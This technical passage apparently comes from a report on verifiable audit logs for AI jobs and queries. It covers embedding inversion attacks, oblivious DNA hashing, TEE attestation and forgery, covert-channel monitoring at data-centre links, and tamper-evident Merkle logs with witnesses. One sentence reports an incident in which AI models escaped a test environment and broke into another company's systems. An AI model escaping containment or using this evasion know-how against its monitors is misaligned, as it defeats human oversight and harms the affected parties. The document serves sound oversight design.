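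Labels only support searches that someone anticipated. If regulators become worried about a particular toxin two years later, the label "chemistry" will be too broad to help. Classifier errors also matter a lot when a category is rare. Suppose 100 of a million queries are about virology, and the classifier recognises 95 of them but also mislabels 1% of the rest as virology. The log would show about 10,100 virology queries, of which only 95 were about virology.

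In biology, users could supply the labels themselves. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes a Biodesign Metadata Exchange, in which a design's origin, editing history and intended use would accompany the DNA order. This could help a supplier assess a new sequence that resembles no known pathogen, but a malicious customer can lie about the intended use.

### Embeddings

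An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. If we treat embeddings as arrows, texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The operator stores each query's embedding, and an investigator later embeds a question with the same model and ranks the records by the angle between their arrows and the question's. Both anthrax questions should rank near the top, and nobody has to choose categories beforehand.

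Embeddings take up a lot of space, however. One with 1,536 four-byte numbers takes 6,144 bytes, about twice as much as an average exchange in the chat-record test by Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues. The files in that test work out at about 3,100 bytes per exchange for the text and its metadata, and about 390 bytes per hash-only record.

Users can also defeat the search by writing in a simple cipher, because the embedding model may not capture the meaning of the enciphered text. A single embedding of a 50-page document captures little of any one paragraph, so the operator would have to split long queries and embed each part.

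### Recovering the text from an embedding

Text can often be recovered from its embedding, although many organisations store embeddings on the assumption that it can't. Morris and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a method called vec2text. One model makes a first guess at the text from the embedding. The attacker embeds that guess, and a second model compares the result with the original embedding and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats the embedding and correction steps until the guesses stop getting closer. In their best setting, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

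Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to two commercial embedding models, from OpenAI and Mistral, and to an older open one, GTR-base. They trained the attack on about 8.8 million short web passages, then tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, with at most five rounds of correction. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces:

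| Text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These rates are lower than 92%, but the test used different texts and a less thorough search, so they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. More training or more rounds might raise the rates. The health result may be partly due to stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which an attack could partly guess without the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how much an attack could recover that way, and their health texts were prompts rather than patient notes. Many of the inexact reconstructions were still close in meaning to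 the originals, but the study didn't measure how often they contained the right names or numbers.

Training the attack against OpenAI's model took only about two and a half days on five graphics cards. Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them. ALGEN, from 2025, needs a few leaked embeddings and query access to the embedding model, while Zero2Text, from 2026, needs only query access. In Zero2Text, a language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

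*Embedding Inference Attack* reports that every attack it reviews requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. An operator who keeps an audit log can't easily withhold the model, because auditors need to run it to search or check the embeddings. The operator should therefore protect logged embeddings about as carefully as the queries themselves.

### Short codes that preserve similarity

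A locality-sensitive hash reduces an embedding to a short string of bits and, unlike an ordinary hash, gives similar inputs similar outputs. In one common method, the software picks a set of random vectors. For each vector, it multiplies the embedding by the vector, number by number, adds up the products, and writes 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it isn't.

Take embeddings of just two numbers and the eight directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 2), (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (3, −1). The embeddings here are invented:

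| Query | Embedding | Code | Bits that match the first query |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do anthrax spores survive in soil? | (0.8, 0.6) | 11111101 | 8 of 8 |
| How long can anthrax spores last in soil? | (0.6, 0.8) | 11011101 | 7 of 8 |
| How long does compost take to mature? | (−0.6, 0.8) | 01011010 | 3 of 8 |

The anthrax questions differ only in the third bit. For the direction (1, −1), the first question gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the software writes 1. The second gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it writes 0.

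For two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees, a random direction produces different bits with probability θ/180. The anthrax questions are about 16 degrees apart, so on average 91% of their bits should match. The compost question is at 90 degrees to the first anthrax question, so about half of their bits should match. Eight bits give only a rough estimate, but with 256 the typical error is two or three percentage points, which is small enough to tell these cases apart. A 256-bit code takes up 32 bytes, 1/192 of the size of the 1,536-number embedding.

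The code also discloses less than the embedding, but it is hard to say how much less. Elaasar and Lopes attacked complete embeddings. They suggested adding noise or reducing the number of dimensions as defences, but tested neither. Anyone who knows the directions and can run the embedding model can still compute the code for a suspected query and look for it in the log. If the operator keeps the directions secret, outsiders can't do this, but they can still see which records resemble each other.

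### Oblivious hashes in DNA screening

Oblivious hashing limits who can search. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which uses oblivious hashing to check DNA orders against a secret list of dangerous sequences. The DNA supplier's software cuts each order into overlapping windows, the shortest of which are 30 letters long. Plain hashes would barely protect these short windows, because the mining chip that Cankaya and colleagues considered could try all 4^30 (about 1.2 × 10^18) possibilities in under two hours.

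SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key k, which a separate key server holds. To hash a window x, the two sides take these steps:

1. The supplier's software turns x into M(x), an element of a mathematical group, raises it to a random secret power β, and sends M(x)^β to the key server.
2. The key server raises this to the power k and returns M(x)^(βk).
3. The software raises the result to the power 1/β, which cancels β and leaves M(x)^k.

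The server never sees the window or its final hash, and the supplier never sees the key. In practice, SecureDNA splits the key among several servers so that, for example, any three of five can do the computation together. The supplier sends the final hashes to a database of dangerous sequences hashed the same way. Because the database includes many mutants and predicted variants, exact matching can catch some altered sequences. In the developers' test on 67 million DNA letters from real orders, every gene the system would have refused was closely related to the hazard it matched.

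The system still reveals the length of an order to the database and, as with any keyed hash, may reveal that two customers' orders share a window. The key servers also have to limit how many hashes anyone can request, or an attacker could test guesses one after another. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found a way around this limit without breaking the cryptography. In version 1.0.8, the servers never verified who was contacting them, so an attacker who tricked a supplier into connecting to a corrupted server could pose as that supplier. Version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw.

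SecureDNA checks orders as they arrive, but Baum and colleagues also suggest a use closer to an audit log. Suppliers would store the hashes of each order. The system might change its key every two weeks, and trusted parties would keep shares of the old keys. After a catastrophe, those parties would release the keys so that investigators could search past orders for the new pathogen. However, anyone with a complete key can also test guesses about every other order from those two weeks. It would be safer for the key holders to jointly hash only the pathogen's windows, without ever assembling the key.

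An operator of a biological design tool could log its users' sequences in this way. The method works less well for ordinary language. Hashing every run of five words would find copied passages but wouldn't match the two anthrax questions, which don't share even three words in a row.

### Encrypted queries

The operator could also log the whole query in encrypted form and let investigators open it under a court order. Baker and Church (2024) propose a similar log for DNA in *Protein design meets biosecurity*. Because a newly designed protein may resemble nothing on a list of known dangers, they want suppliers to log every sequence they make, encrypted where necessary to protect trade secrets. Investigators could search the log only in exceptional circumstances and by criteria set in advance, a policy they call "selective revelation".

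Once investigators can read the sequences, they can use far better search methods. *Enhancing privacy in biosecurity with watermarked protein design* describes an authority that holds every sequence and traces a harmful sample to its source by alignment, which scores how well two sequences match despite mutations. But investigators can't search encrypted records by content at all, so they need another way to decide which ones to open. They could use a label or a short code to narrow down the candidates, then read the decrypted text to see which ones matter.

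Each customer should have a separate key. If a single key covers a day's queries, a court order about one customer exposes every customer's queries from that day. The operator should also pad the encrypted text to a few standard lengths, since Kao's point about revealing record lengths applies to encrypted queries too.

| Field | What an auditor can find | What a reader of the log can learn | Size | How to check it against the query |
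|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash | One exact text, with its salt | Almost nothing | 32 bytes | Exact match |
| Category label | Subjects chosen in advance | The subject | A few bytes | Rerun the classifier |
| Embedding | Similar meanings | Often much of the text | About 6 kB for 1,536 numbers | Rerun the model, allow small differences |
| Locality-sensitive hash | Similar meanings, less precisely | Which queries are alike; further leakage untested | 32 bytes for 256 bits | As for the embedding, allow a few changed bits |
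| Oblivious hash | Exact windows, with the key holders' help | Length and shared windows | 32 bytes per window, or 31 kB for 1,000 DNA letters | Exact match, with the key holders' help |
| Encrypted query | Nothing before opening, everything after | Length, unless padded | About the size of the query | Decrypt and compare with the hash |

No published trial appears to have put embeddings, similarity-preserving codes or oblivious hashes of queries into signed records of AI jobs. The closest is the test by Ortiz-Gárces and colleagues, whose records an auditor could filter by model, language or time but not by subject. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* lists encrypted sequence logs and audit trails of design metadata among possible safeguards. Berke and colleagues recommended in June 2026 that groups of DNA suppliers pilot voluntary submission of audit trails. Nobody knows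 yet how many relevant queries an investigator would find in a real AI log, or how many irrelevant ones they would have to open.

### Tying the representation to the query

An operator could log the hash of an anthrax query next to the embedding of a cake recipe. The signature would be valid, and no search for anthrax would bring up the record. To find false representations, auditors therefore have to choose records at random, ask for the original queries and salts, check the hashes, and recompute the representations. As with the licence checks on training data, checking a few hundred records would probably expose widespread falsification but almost certainly miss a single false record among a million.

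The auditor needs the exact model to recompute an embedding, so the record should include the model's name, its version and, if possible, a hash of its weights. The record should also state how the operator split long queries and whether it rescaled the embedding's numbers. Different chips can round the same calculation differently, so the auditor should accept a very small angle between the logged and recomputed embeddings. In a locality-sensitive hash, rounding can flip a bit when the sum that determines it is close to zero.

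The auditor can't compare embeddings from different models directly. The three models that Elaasar and Lopes tested produce lists of 768, 1,536 and 1,024 numbers, and even when two models produce lists of the same length, the numbers in matching positions don't mean the same thing. If the operator changes models every year, an investigator who searches five years of records has to embed the question with five models, so someone has to keep all the old ones. If the operator used a commercial model that its vendor has since withdrawn, nobody can search or check those records any more. Using an open model avoids this problem if the auditor keeps a copy of its weights.

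The operator could instead embed the old queries again with the new model and add the results as new signed entries that point to the old ones. This works only if the operator still has the original queries, and the auditor would have to sample the new entries too. The ALGEN attack learns a formula that converts one model's embeddings into approximations of another's. If the original queries are gone, the auditor might be able to use a similar formula to search old records, with some loss of accuracy.

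Oblivious hashes are easier to update. Baum and colleagues describe a way to move stored hashes to a new key without the original sequences. In principle, raising the old hash M(x)^k to the power k′/k gives M(x)^k′, the hash under the new key k′. But whoever does the conversion could swap one hash for another, so the auditor would need proof that each new hash came from its old counterpart.

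## Who makes the record and who signs it

A valid signature on a job record shows that someone with the signing key approved those exact bytes. The record's accuracy depends on the capture point, where software or a device first computes the hashes, and on who controls it. For the clinical fine-tuning job, the capture point could be the company's training script, a cloud provider's control software, a protected processor, or a device on the cables entering the data centre.

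### The operator's own software

To capture the job in its own software, the company would add three steps to the training script:

1. Before training, the script hashes the starting weights, the code and the configuration, and builds a Merkle tree over the notes.
2. After training, it hashes the final weights and adds up the compute.
3. It writes the record in canonical form, has a signing service sign it with the company's key, and submits it to the log.

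This needs no new hardware and gives the fullest record. The script has the notes in readable form, along with the random seed, the job's purpose and its link to an earlier checkpoint. Similar formats are in preparation for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) is a draft of one that puts an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces into a single signed record. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes internet standards.)

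However, the auditor has to trust everyone who can change the script. An engineer could make it hash one folder and train on another, or turn logging off for one run. Software that nobody has tampered with can also miss events. Writing about AgentTrace, a tool that records agents' sessions, Khare explains that a recorder placed between an agent and its tools captures only the requests that pass through it.

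Even so, the company can't easily disown a false record that it has signed, and other evidence may contradict it.

### The cloud host

If the company rents its chips, the cloud host can make a second record from its billing data. The host's software adds a hash of the disk image the company asks it to start, and the host signs the record with its own key.

The auditor can compare this with the company's record, which lists 81 minutes of work that fits on one H100. If the host assigned the company 64 H100s for those 81 minutes, the company has to explain what the other 63 were doing. The host still can't see whether the chips read the clinical notes. The hash of the disk image isn't enough to establish this, because the company can download more software after the machine starts.

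The auditor has to trust the host to report honestly, even about a customer who pays it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a scheme in which cloud providers vouch for the location of their machines, assumes that a provider won't attack its own hardware because its reputation would suffer. This assumption is reasonable for a large provider with thousands of customers, but weaker if the provider owns part of the AI company.

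### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that encrypts a program's memory and isolates the program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software it started. In the terms of IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023), which describes the general architecture, a "root of trust" signs measurements of other components, and someone else evaluates them. For a TEE, the exchange usually works like this:

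1. The auditor sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor hashes the program and its configuration as they load. This hash is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The auditor checks the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with that of an approved program, and checks that the random number is the one it sent.

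The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, builds a record on top of this. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. It wants to keep the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't write for the machine, but an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the agency used the declared model and rubric. The agency's software first cleans each proposal, removing hidden text and metadata that might contain instructions to the model. The cleaned text then goes into the TEE, where the model scores it. Before anything leaves, the TEE signs a bundle that includes these items:

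| Item | What it covers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission hash | The file exactly as submitted | Anyone with the file |
| Cleaned-text hash | The proposal after cleaning | Anyone with the file and the cleaning software |
| Model-input hash | The system prompt, rubric and cleaned text | Only someone with access to the secret rubric |
| Output hash | The scores and comments | Anyone with the bundle, which contains the output |
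| Measurement | The program, model weights, rubric, prompt template and settings | Anyone, against a published list of approved hashes |

The bundle also contains the attestation and a timestamp from an outside authority. The TEE creates a new signing key for each session, and the attestation certifies that key, so the signature is tied to one launch of one program.

According to Bicakci, an outsider can check that the attestation leads back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement matches the approved list, the output matches its hash, the submission hash matches the original file, and the timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates the dispute. An applicant can therefore confirm which model and rubric the agency loaded without reading either.

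None of these five checks covers the cleaning, which happens outside the TEE. If the software dropped a paragraph that would have raised the score, the submission hash would still match. To detect this, the auditor has to clean the original file again and compare the result with the cleaned-text hash. The agency could also approve a bad configuration if it maintains the list of approved hashes itself, so Bicakci prefers that an independent body maintain it. Bicakci proposes an architecture and reports no measurements from a working system. Bicakci also states that attestation doesn't show that the scores are fair or scientifically correct.

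The clinical job could use the same pattern. A training program inside the TEE would hash the notes as it read them, train the model, hash the final weights and sign the record. The measurement would identify the program, but someone would still have to read its code to check that it trains on the notes it hashes. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE technology, explains that the hardware protects the environment, not the program running inside it. An attacker who exploits a bug after launch can misuse a program whose measurement was correct. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation at launch is well established, but continuous attestation of running software remains largely undefined.

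### When the operator owns the machine

TEEs mainly protect cloud customers from the cloud company's software and staff. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design is meant to protect customers even if the cloud company misuses the software that divides up its machines, but it relies on the company not to attack the chips physically. If the AI company under investigation owns the machine, the auditor would have to trust that company not to attack the chips.

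Organisations far smaller than AI companies could carry out such attacks. In 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access extract a processor's attestation keys. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for checking proprietary software, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. With the keys, the machine's owner can forge attestations for programs that never ran. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, which relies on the affected processors. It also reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) said the new research did not change that position.

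*Attestable Audit* therefore proposes hosting the TEE with a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, that has no reason to cheat either side. The auditor then needs to know that the TEE is actually running there. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who runs a job on a machine within reach but makes it appear to have run on a trusted organisation's machine. It proposes that the organisation endorse its own TEEs. In *Proof of Cloud*, the provider certifies a small security chip, called a TPM, in each machine, and the auditor matches a signed statement from that chip with the TEE's attestation.

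A neutral host is practical for an audit program or a small fine-tuning job, but much harder to arrange for a company that trains on tens of thousands of its own chips. For such companies, other researchers have proposed putting tamper-proof enclosures around the chips or adding components that monitor memory traffic.

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a shared format for attested records of AI agents. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. They introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to it.

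The example record published with *TRACE v0.1* (2026) identifies the agent, the model and the hash of its weights. It also gives the hardware platform and measurement, a hash of the policy in force, the sensitivity class of the data, a hash and count of tool calls, and the address of a log entry. Most of the format comes from existing standards. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists RFC 9711 for the envelope, RFC 9334 for the roles of the parties, and a draft called SCITT for the log. Version 0.1 is a developer preview that supports Intel and AMD TEEs and Nvidia's H100. Its maintainers warn of incompatible changes before version 1.0.

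A compute log would also need three things the example lacks: a field for the compute used, a root for the training dataset, and hashes of queries and answers other than the tool calls. If the agent uses another company's model over the internet, its own TEE can't hash the weights and has to rely on that company for the hash.

A TRACE record can show that a specified workload ran under recorded conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal (Mboizi, 2026). TRACE's backers claim a good deal more. Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, says users can prove what AI agents "actually did" (OPAQUE, 2026). According to the project's documentation, TRACE also does not protect TEEs from side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. TRACE depends on the hardware's attestation, so an owner who can forge attestations can forge TRACE records too.

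OPAQUE cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a constrained test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. But TRACE's reference software enforces policy when an agent calls a tool, so it may have nothing to record if the agent gets out another way.

The Linux Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software package in ten weeks. Automated systems may have made many of those downloads, so the figure is weak evidence of how many organisations produce TRACE records. The foundation initially named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE have since removed all mention of the coalition.

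### A device on the network links

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* moves the capture point to the edge of the data centre. The device sits between the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic and the internal network, on every link to the outside. An outgoing packet passes through it as follows:

1. A component called a warden overwrites header fields that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen port numbers.
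2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
3. A hash processor hashes the contents of a group of packets.
4. The packets continue to the customer, while the hashes go to the auditor over a separate optical fibre.

Incoming packets get the same treatment in reverse.

The operator will worry that the auditor's equipment sends out more than hashes, perhaps parts of customers' conversations. An optical splitter on the auditor's fibre divides the light and gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator then hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the fibre carries only those hashes. The splitter is passive glass with no software to corrupt, and optical isolators prevent the operator from sending light into the auditor's branch.

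Timing could still leak information, so the hashes also pass through an operator-controlled component that sends them on a fixed schedule. The auditor uses another splitter to check that this component hasn't altered them.

The warden needs random numbers for the header fields. Anyone who chose these numbers alone could use them to hide messages, so the operator and the auditor generate them together. Each commits to a number, and they reveal the numbers only after both have committed. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator chose 0110 and the auditor chose 1011, the result is 1101. Neither party knows the other's number when it chooses its own, so neither can control the result.

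With these arrangements, the two sides don't have to agree on a processor that both trust, but they do have to physically inspect the building to make sure that no other link leaves it. Cankaya and colleagues mention radio emissions and signals on power lines as possible ways around the device. They also estimate that an operator could hide up to about 40 megabits of data per second in the wording of a fully used cluster's answers.

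The device captures traffic rather than jobs. In the clinical example, it would hash the notes when they entered the data centre and the final weights if they left. If the company served the finished model from the same building, only queries and answers would cross the boundary. The company would still have to write the job record and keep the original traffic, at most about 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips. The auditor could then pick a hash and demand the data behind it. If the gateway left some traffic encrypted, the company would also have to store the keys.

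Cankaya and colleagues don't specify a signature. Both parties receive the hashes and can timestamp them on arrival, so neither needs the other's signature to know what the device sent. They would both have to sign a shared list to convince a court or a treaty body.

So far this is only a design. It was published in April 2026 and is also listed on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Cankaya and colleagues say it still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of the 100-gigabit-per-second links common at the edge of a data centre. The individual parts have stronger precedents, as other researchers have built wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second, and Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to timestamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a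 small team of engineers a few months.

### Storing, replacing and revoking keys

If the company keeps its signing key in an ordinary file, an intruder can copy it without leaving a trace. A TPM or a dedicated signing device can keep the key inside and return only signatures. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, a set of requirements for AI-agent software, requires a key sealed in a TEE or TPM at one of its levels. An intruder who controls the training script can still use the device to sign false records, but can't copy the key and use it later.

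The company should also rotate its keys (replace them regularly) so that one stolen key affects fewer records. The company uses the old key to sign a statement naming the new one, then destroys the old private key. The auditor keeps the old public key to check past records. Bicakci's TEE, for example, uses each key for only one session.

Suppose a thief copies the company's key on 10 June and the company notices on 1 July. The record of the clinical job has been in the log since 3 March. The thief can sign a different version with the same date, but can't put it in the original's place without changing the log's root. If the thief submits the forgery in June, the log will show that it arrived three months late.

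The thief has more freedom with jobs that the company hasn't logged yet. If the company submits its records weekly, a job that ends on 9 June might not reach the log until 15 June, and the thief could submit a false record of it on 12 June. The auditor would then have two records with valid signatures, and the false one would be the earlier entry. The thief can also invent jobs that never took place. A rule that operators must submit records within an hour of a job's end would greatly limit this.

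Once the company discovers the theft, it revokes the key by publishing a notice that names the key and the date from which nobody should trust it. The auditor must compare that date with the time each record entered the log, because the thief can write any date inside a forged record. The records logged between 10 June and 1 July are in doubt, so the company has to check them and sign the genuine ones again with its new key.

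A dishonest company could also falsely report that its key was stolen to disown an embarrassing record. To discourage this, the rules could hold the company responsible for everything logged under its key before it reported the theft, unless it can prove a forgery.

These precautions mainly protect the company from outsiders and do less to protect the auditor from the company. An operator that signs its own records has the same access as someone who stole the key, and it can also alter the evidence behind the records. A TEE or an outside signer keeps the key from the operator.

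A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen record-signing key. The thief can forge a report that an approved program ran, then use that report to certify any new signing key. The company can't fix this by changing its own keys, so the auditor has to stop accepting reports from the affected chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates that software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys.

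An auditor may need to check a record many years after it was signed, so signatures also have to withstand advances in code-breaking. Mboizi reports that TRACE includes protection against future quantum computers. If someone breaks an older signature scheme, auditors can still use a dated root outside the operator's control to tell records logged before the break from later forgeries, as long as the hash function remains secure.

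| Capture point | What it can record | Who controls the signing key | What the auditor has to trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's software | Data, code, settings, weights, purpose and compute | Operator | Operator's staff and software | False hashes, logging switched off, events missed by accident |
| Cloud host | Chips assigned, times of use, disk image at startup | Host | Host's honesty and independence from the operator | Collusion, no view of the data, no separate host |
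| TEE | Program loaded, plus whatever inputs and outputs that program hashes | TEE, under a key certified by attestation | Chip's manufacturer, whoever has physical access, and the approved program | Physical attack, stolen attestation keys, flawed program, altered input before the TEE |
| Network device | Hashes of traffic that enters or leaves | Not specified; both parties could sign | Its own components, the splitters and physical inspection of the site | Another way out of the building, messages hidden in answers, work that stays inside |

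## How an append-only log exposes changed, deleted or conflicting records

A signature protects a single record, but an operator can still delete a signed record or sign a different one to replace it. The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each link covers a record and the link before it. Take three job records, R1, R2 and R3:

| Link | Computation | After an edit to R2 |
|---|---|---|
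| L1 | H(R1) | same |
| L2 | H(L1 ‖ R2) | different |
| L3 | H(L2 ‖ R3) | different |

If the operator edits R2 but not the stored links, an auditor who recomputes the chain will get different values for L2 and every later link. But an operator that holds the whole chain can recompute L2 and L3 and overwrite the old values in a fraction of a second. It can also drop R2 and set the last link to H(L1 ‖ R3), and either way the rebuilt chain passes every internal check.

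The operator can't change a copy of L3 that someone else holds. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about a free program that keeps chained logs of AI agents' actions, explains that an outside party can detect a rebuilt log by regularly storing the record count and the latest link.

Chains are slow to check, though. To confirm that today's link extends one from 500,000 records ago, the auditor has to rehash all 500,000 records. A Merkle tree reduces this to about twenty hashes.

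### Signed roots and their two proofs

The best-tested logs of this kind hold web certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the real google.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and sometimes issue one to the wrong party. Certificate Transparency makes these errors visible by putting certificates in public logs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification with the number RFC 9162, describe how a log works:

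1. Someone, usually the authority, submits a certificate, and the log's keeper returns a signed receipt.
2. Within a fixed maximum delay, the keeper adds the certificate to a Merkle tree.
3. The keeper signs the tree's root together with the number of entries and the time.

The receipt is only a promise to add the certificate within the maximum delay. The keeper may also hand out a signed root as old as that delay, so a bad certificate can stay hidden for twice as long, or two days if the maximum delay is one day.

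A job log can use the same tree. Suppose it holds seven job records, and write h3 for the hash of record 3, h12 for the hash of h1 and h2 joined together, and so on. The root is H(h1234 ‖ h567). An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 4, it consists of h3, h12 and h567, and the auditor takes these steps:

1. Hash record 4 to get h4.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
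4. Hash h1234 with h567 and compare the result with the signed root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 2^30 records (about 1.07 billion), the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Laurie and colleagues also put one byte in front of records and a different byte in front of pairs of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

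A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor kept the signed root from when the log had three records, which was H(h12 ‖ h3). The proof that the seven-record tree extends it consists of h3, h4, h12 and h567:

1. Hash h12 with h3 and compare the result with the old root.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
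4. Hash h1234 with h567 and compare the result with the new root.

The values h12 and h3 appear in both calculations. If the operator had changed one of the first three records, they would have to find a hash collision to produce both roots from the same pair of values. For 2^30 records, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes, and the auditor doesn't need to see any of the records.

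### Split views and witnesses

Consistency proofs only connect the roots that one reader has seen. An operator could keep two logs under the same name, one with the clinical fine-tuning job for the regulator and one without it for the hospital. As long as the operator only appended to each log, both readers would receive valid proofs for years. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view defeats their audit, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

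If the hospital and the regulator compared their signed roots for the same number of records and found that they differed, the operator's signatures would prove the fraud. Engineers call this comparison gossip. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, also lists witnesses, anonymous communication and blockchains as defences. Anonymous readers are harder to deceive because the operator doesn't know which version to give them.

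A witness does the comparison before anyone relies on a root. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft specification, applies the idea to a log that an organisation keeps on its own machines. The records stay private, and only signed roots go to the witness:

1. The operator sends its new root, the root before it and a consistency proof between them.
2. The witness checks that the earlier root is the last one that it accepted for this log.
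3. It checks the proof.
4. If both checks succeed, the witness countersigns the new root and stores it. If either fails, it refuses.

The second step matters because an operator with two logs can produce valid proofs within each of them. A service that only adds a time and a signature, without storing the last root, would countersign roots from both. Mih also requires witnesses to treat a failed check as evidence of tampering, not as an error to retry. A service run by the operator doesn't count as a witness.

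One honest witness can confirm that the roots it saw belong to one growing log, but the auditor needs countersignatures from several witnesses on a fixed list to rule out a split view. If the auditor requires N countersignatures from a list of M witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2N countersignatures in total, so at least 2N − M witnesses would have to sign both. If the auditor requires ten of fifteen, for example, the operator would need five dishonest witnesses. Requiring only seven would let the operator present conflicting roots without any dishonest witnesses, by showing one version to seven witnesses and the other to a different seven.

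The witnesses must also be independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses are in use, each with a trusted custodian. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it, so an auditor shouldn't count the devices as 15 independent witnesses. An earlier network from the same team watched several software logs, including Sigstore, a service that signs open-source software and publicly logs the signatures.

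Even with honest witnesses, an operator can show a reader old roots. Sigsum (2021), a project that builds logs of signatures, outlined an attack in which the witnesses have signed six successive roots, but a targeted reader receives only the first three. Everything this reader sees is genuine, but a record that the attacker added later stays hidden. Readers can defend themselves by rejecting any root whose countersignature is too old. The check is easy to forget. Valsorda notes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to adding such a log to a directory of encryption keys, that his original code left it out, and the fix took about 15 lines.

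### Removing one record

Suppose the clinical job is record 3 and the company wants to remove it. The result depends on whether a witness has already signed a root that covers the record.

The company can delete a record undetected if the witness has not yet signed a root that includes it. In this example, the witness last signed h12, the root for two records. The company deletes record 3, the clinical job, and moves the next job's record into its place, so the root for three records is H(h12 ‖ h4) instead of H(h12 ‖ h3). It sends this root to the witness with h4 as the proof. The witness hashes its stored h12 with h4, gets the new root and countersigns. No later proof will reveal the deletion. Mih therefore forbids operators to claim more for entries after the last witnessed root than they could for an unwitnessed log.

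Another party may still hold evidence. If the cloud host received a signed receipt for record 3, it can demand an inclusion proof, which the company can't produce.

Suppose the company deletes record 3 after the witness has signed the three-record root, H(h12 ‖ h3). It moves record 4 into third place and adds another job, so the four-record root is H(h12 ‖ H(h4 ‖ h5)). To get this new root countersigned, the company has to give the witness a single hash for the third record that fits both roots. The witness can rebuild only the old root with h3 and only the new root with h4, so it refuses to sign.

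The company could show the auditor the new root without a countersignature, but an auditor who requires one will reject it. The company could also stop sending roots and blame a technical fault. Mih has operators declare a maximum interval between roots so that a missing root is detectable. Similarly, if no certificates arrive during a certificate log's maximum delay, its keeper signs the unchanged root again with a new timestamp.

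The company could also start a second log under another name and leave the clinical job out of it. Mih concedes that witnessing a log doesn't show that its keeper has no others. A regulator could require each operator to register one log and reject records from any other, though this wouldn't reveal a job that the operator never submitted to any log.

### What a timestamp shows

The company itself recorded the clinical job's end time as 10:21. For independent evidence, it can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the current time and signs both. Timestamping the log's root covers every record below it. A witness can also provide this evidence by including the time in its countersignature.

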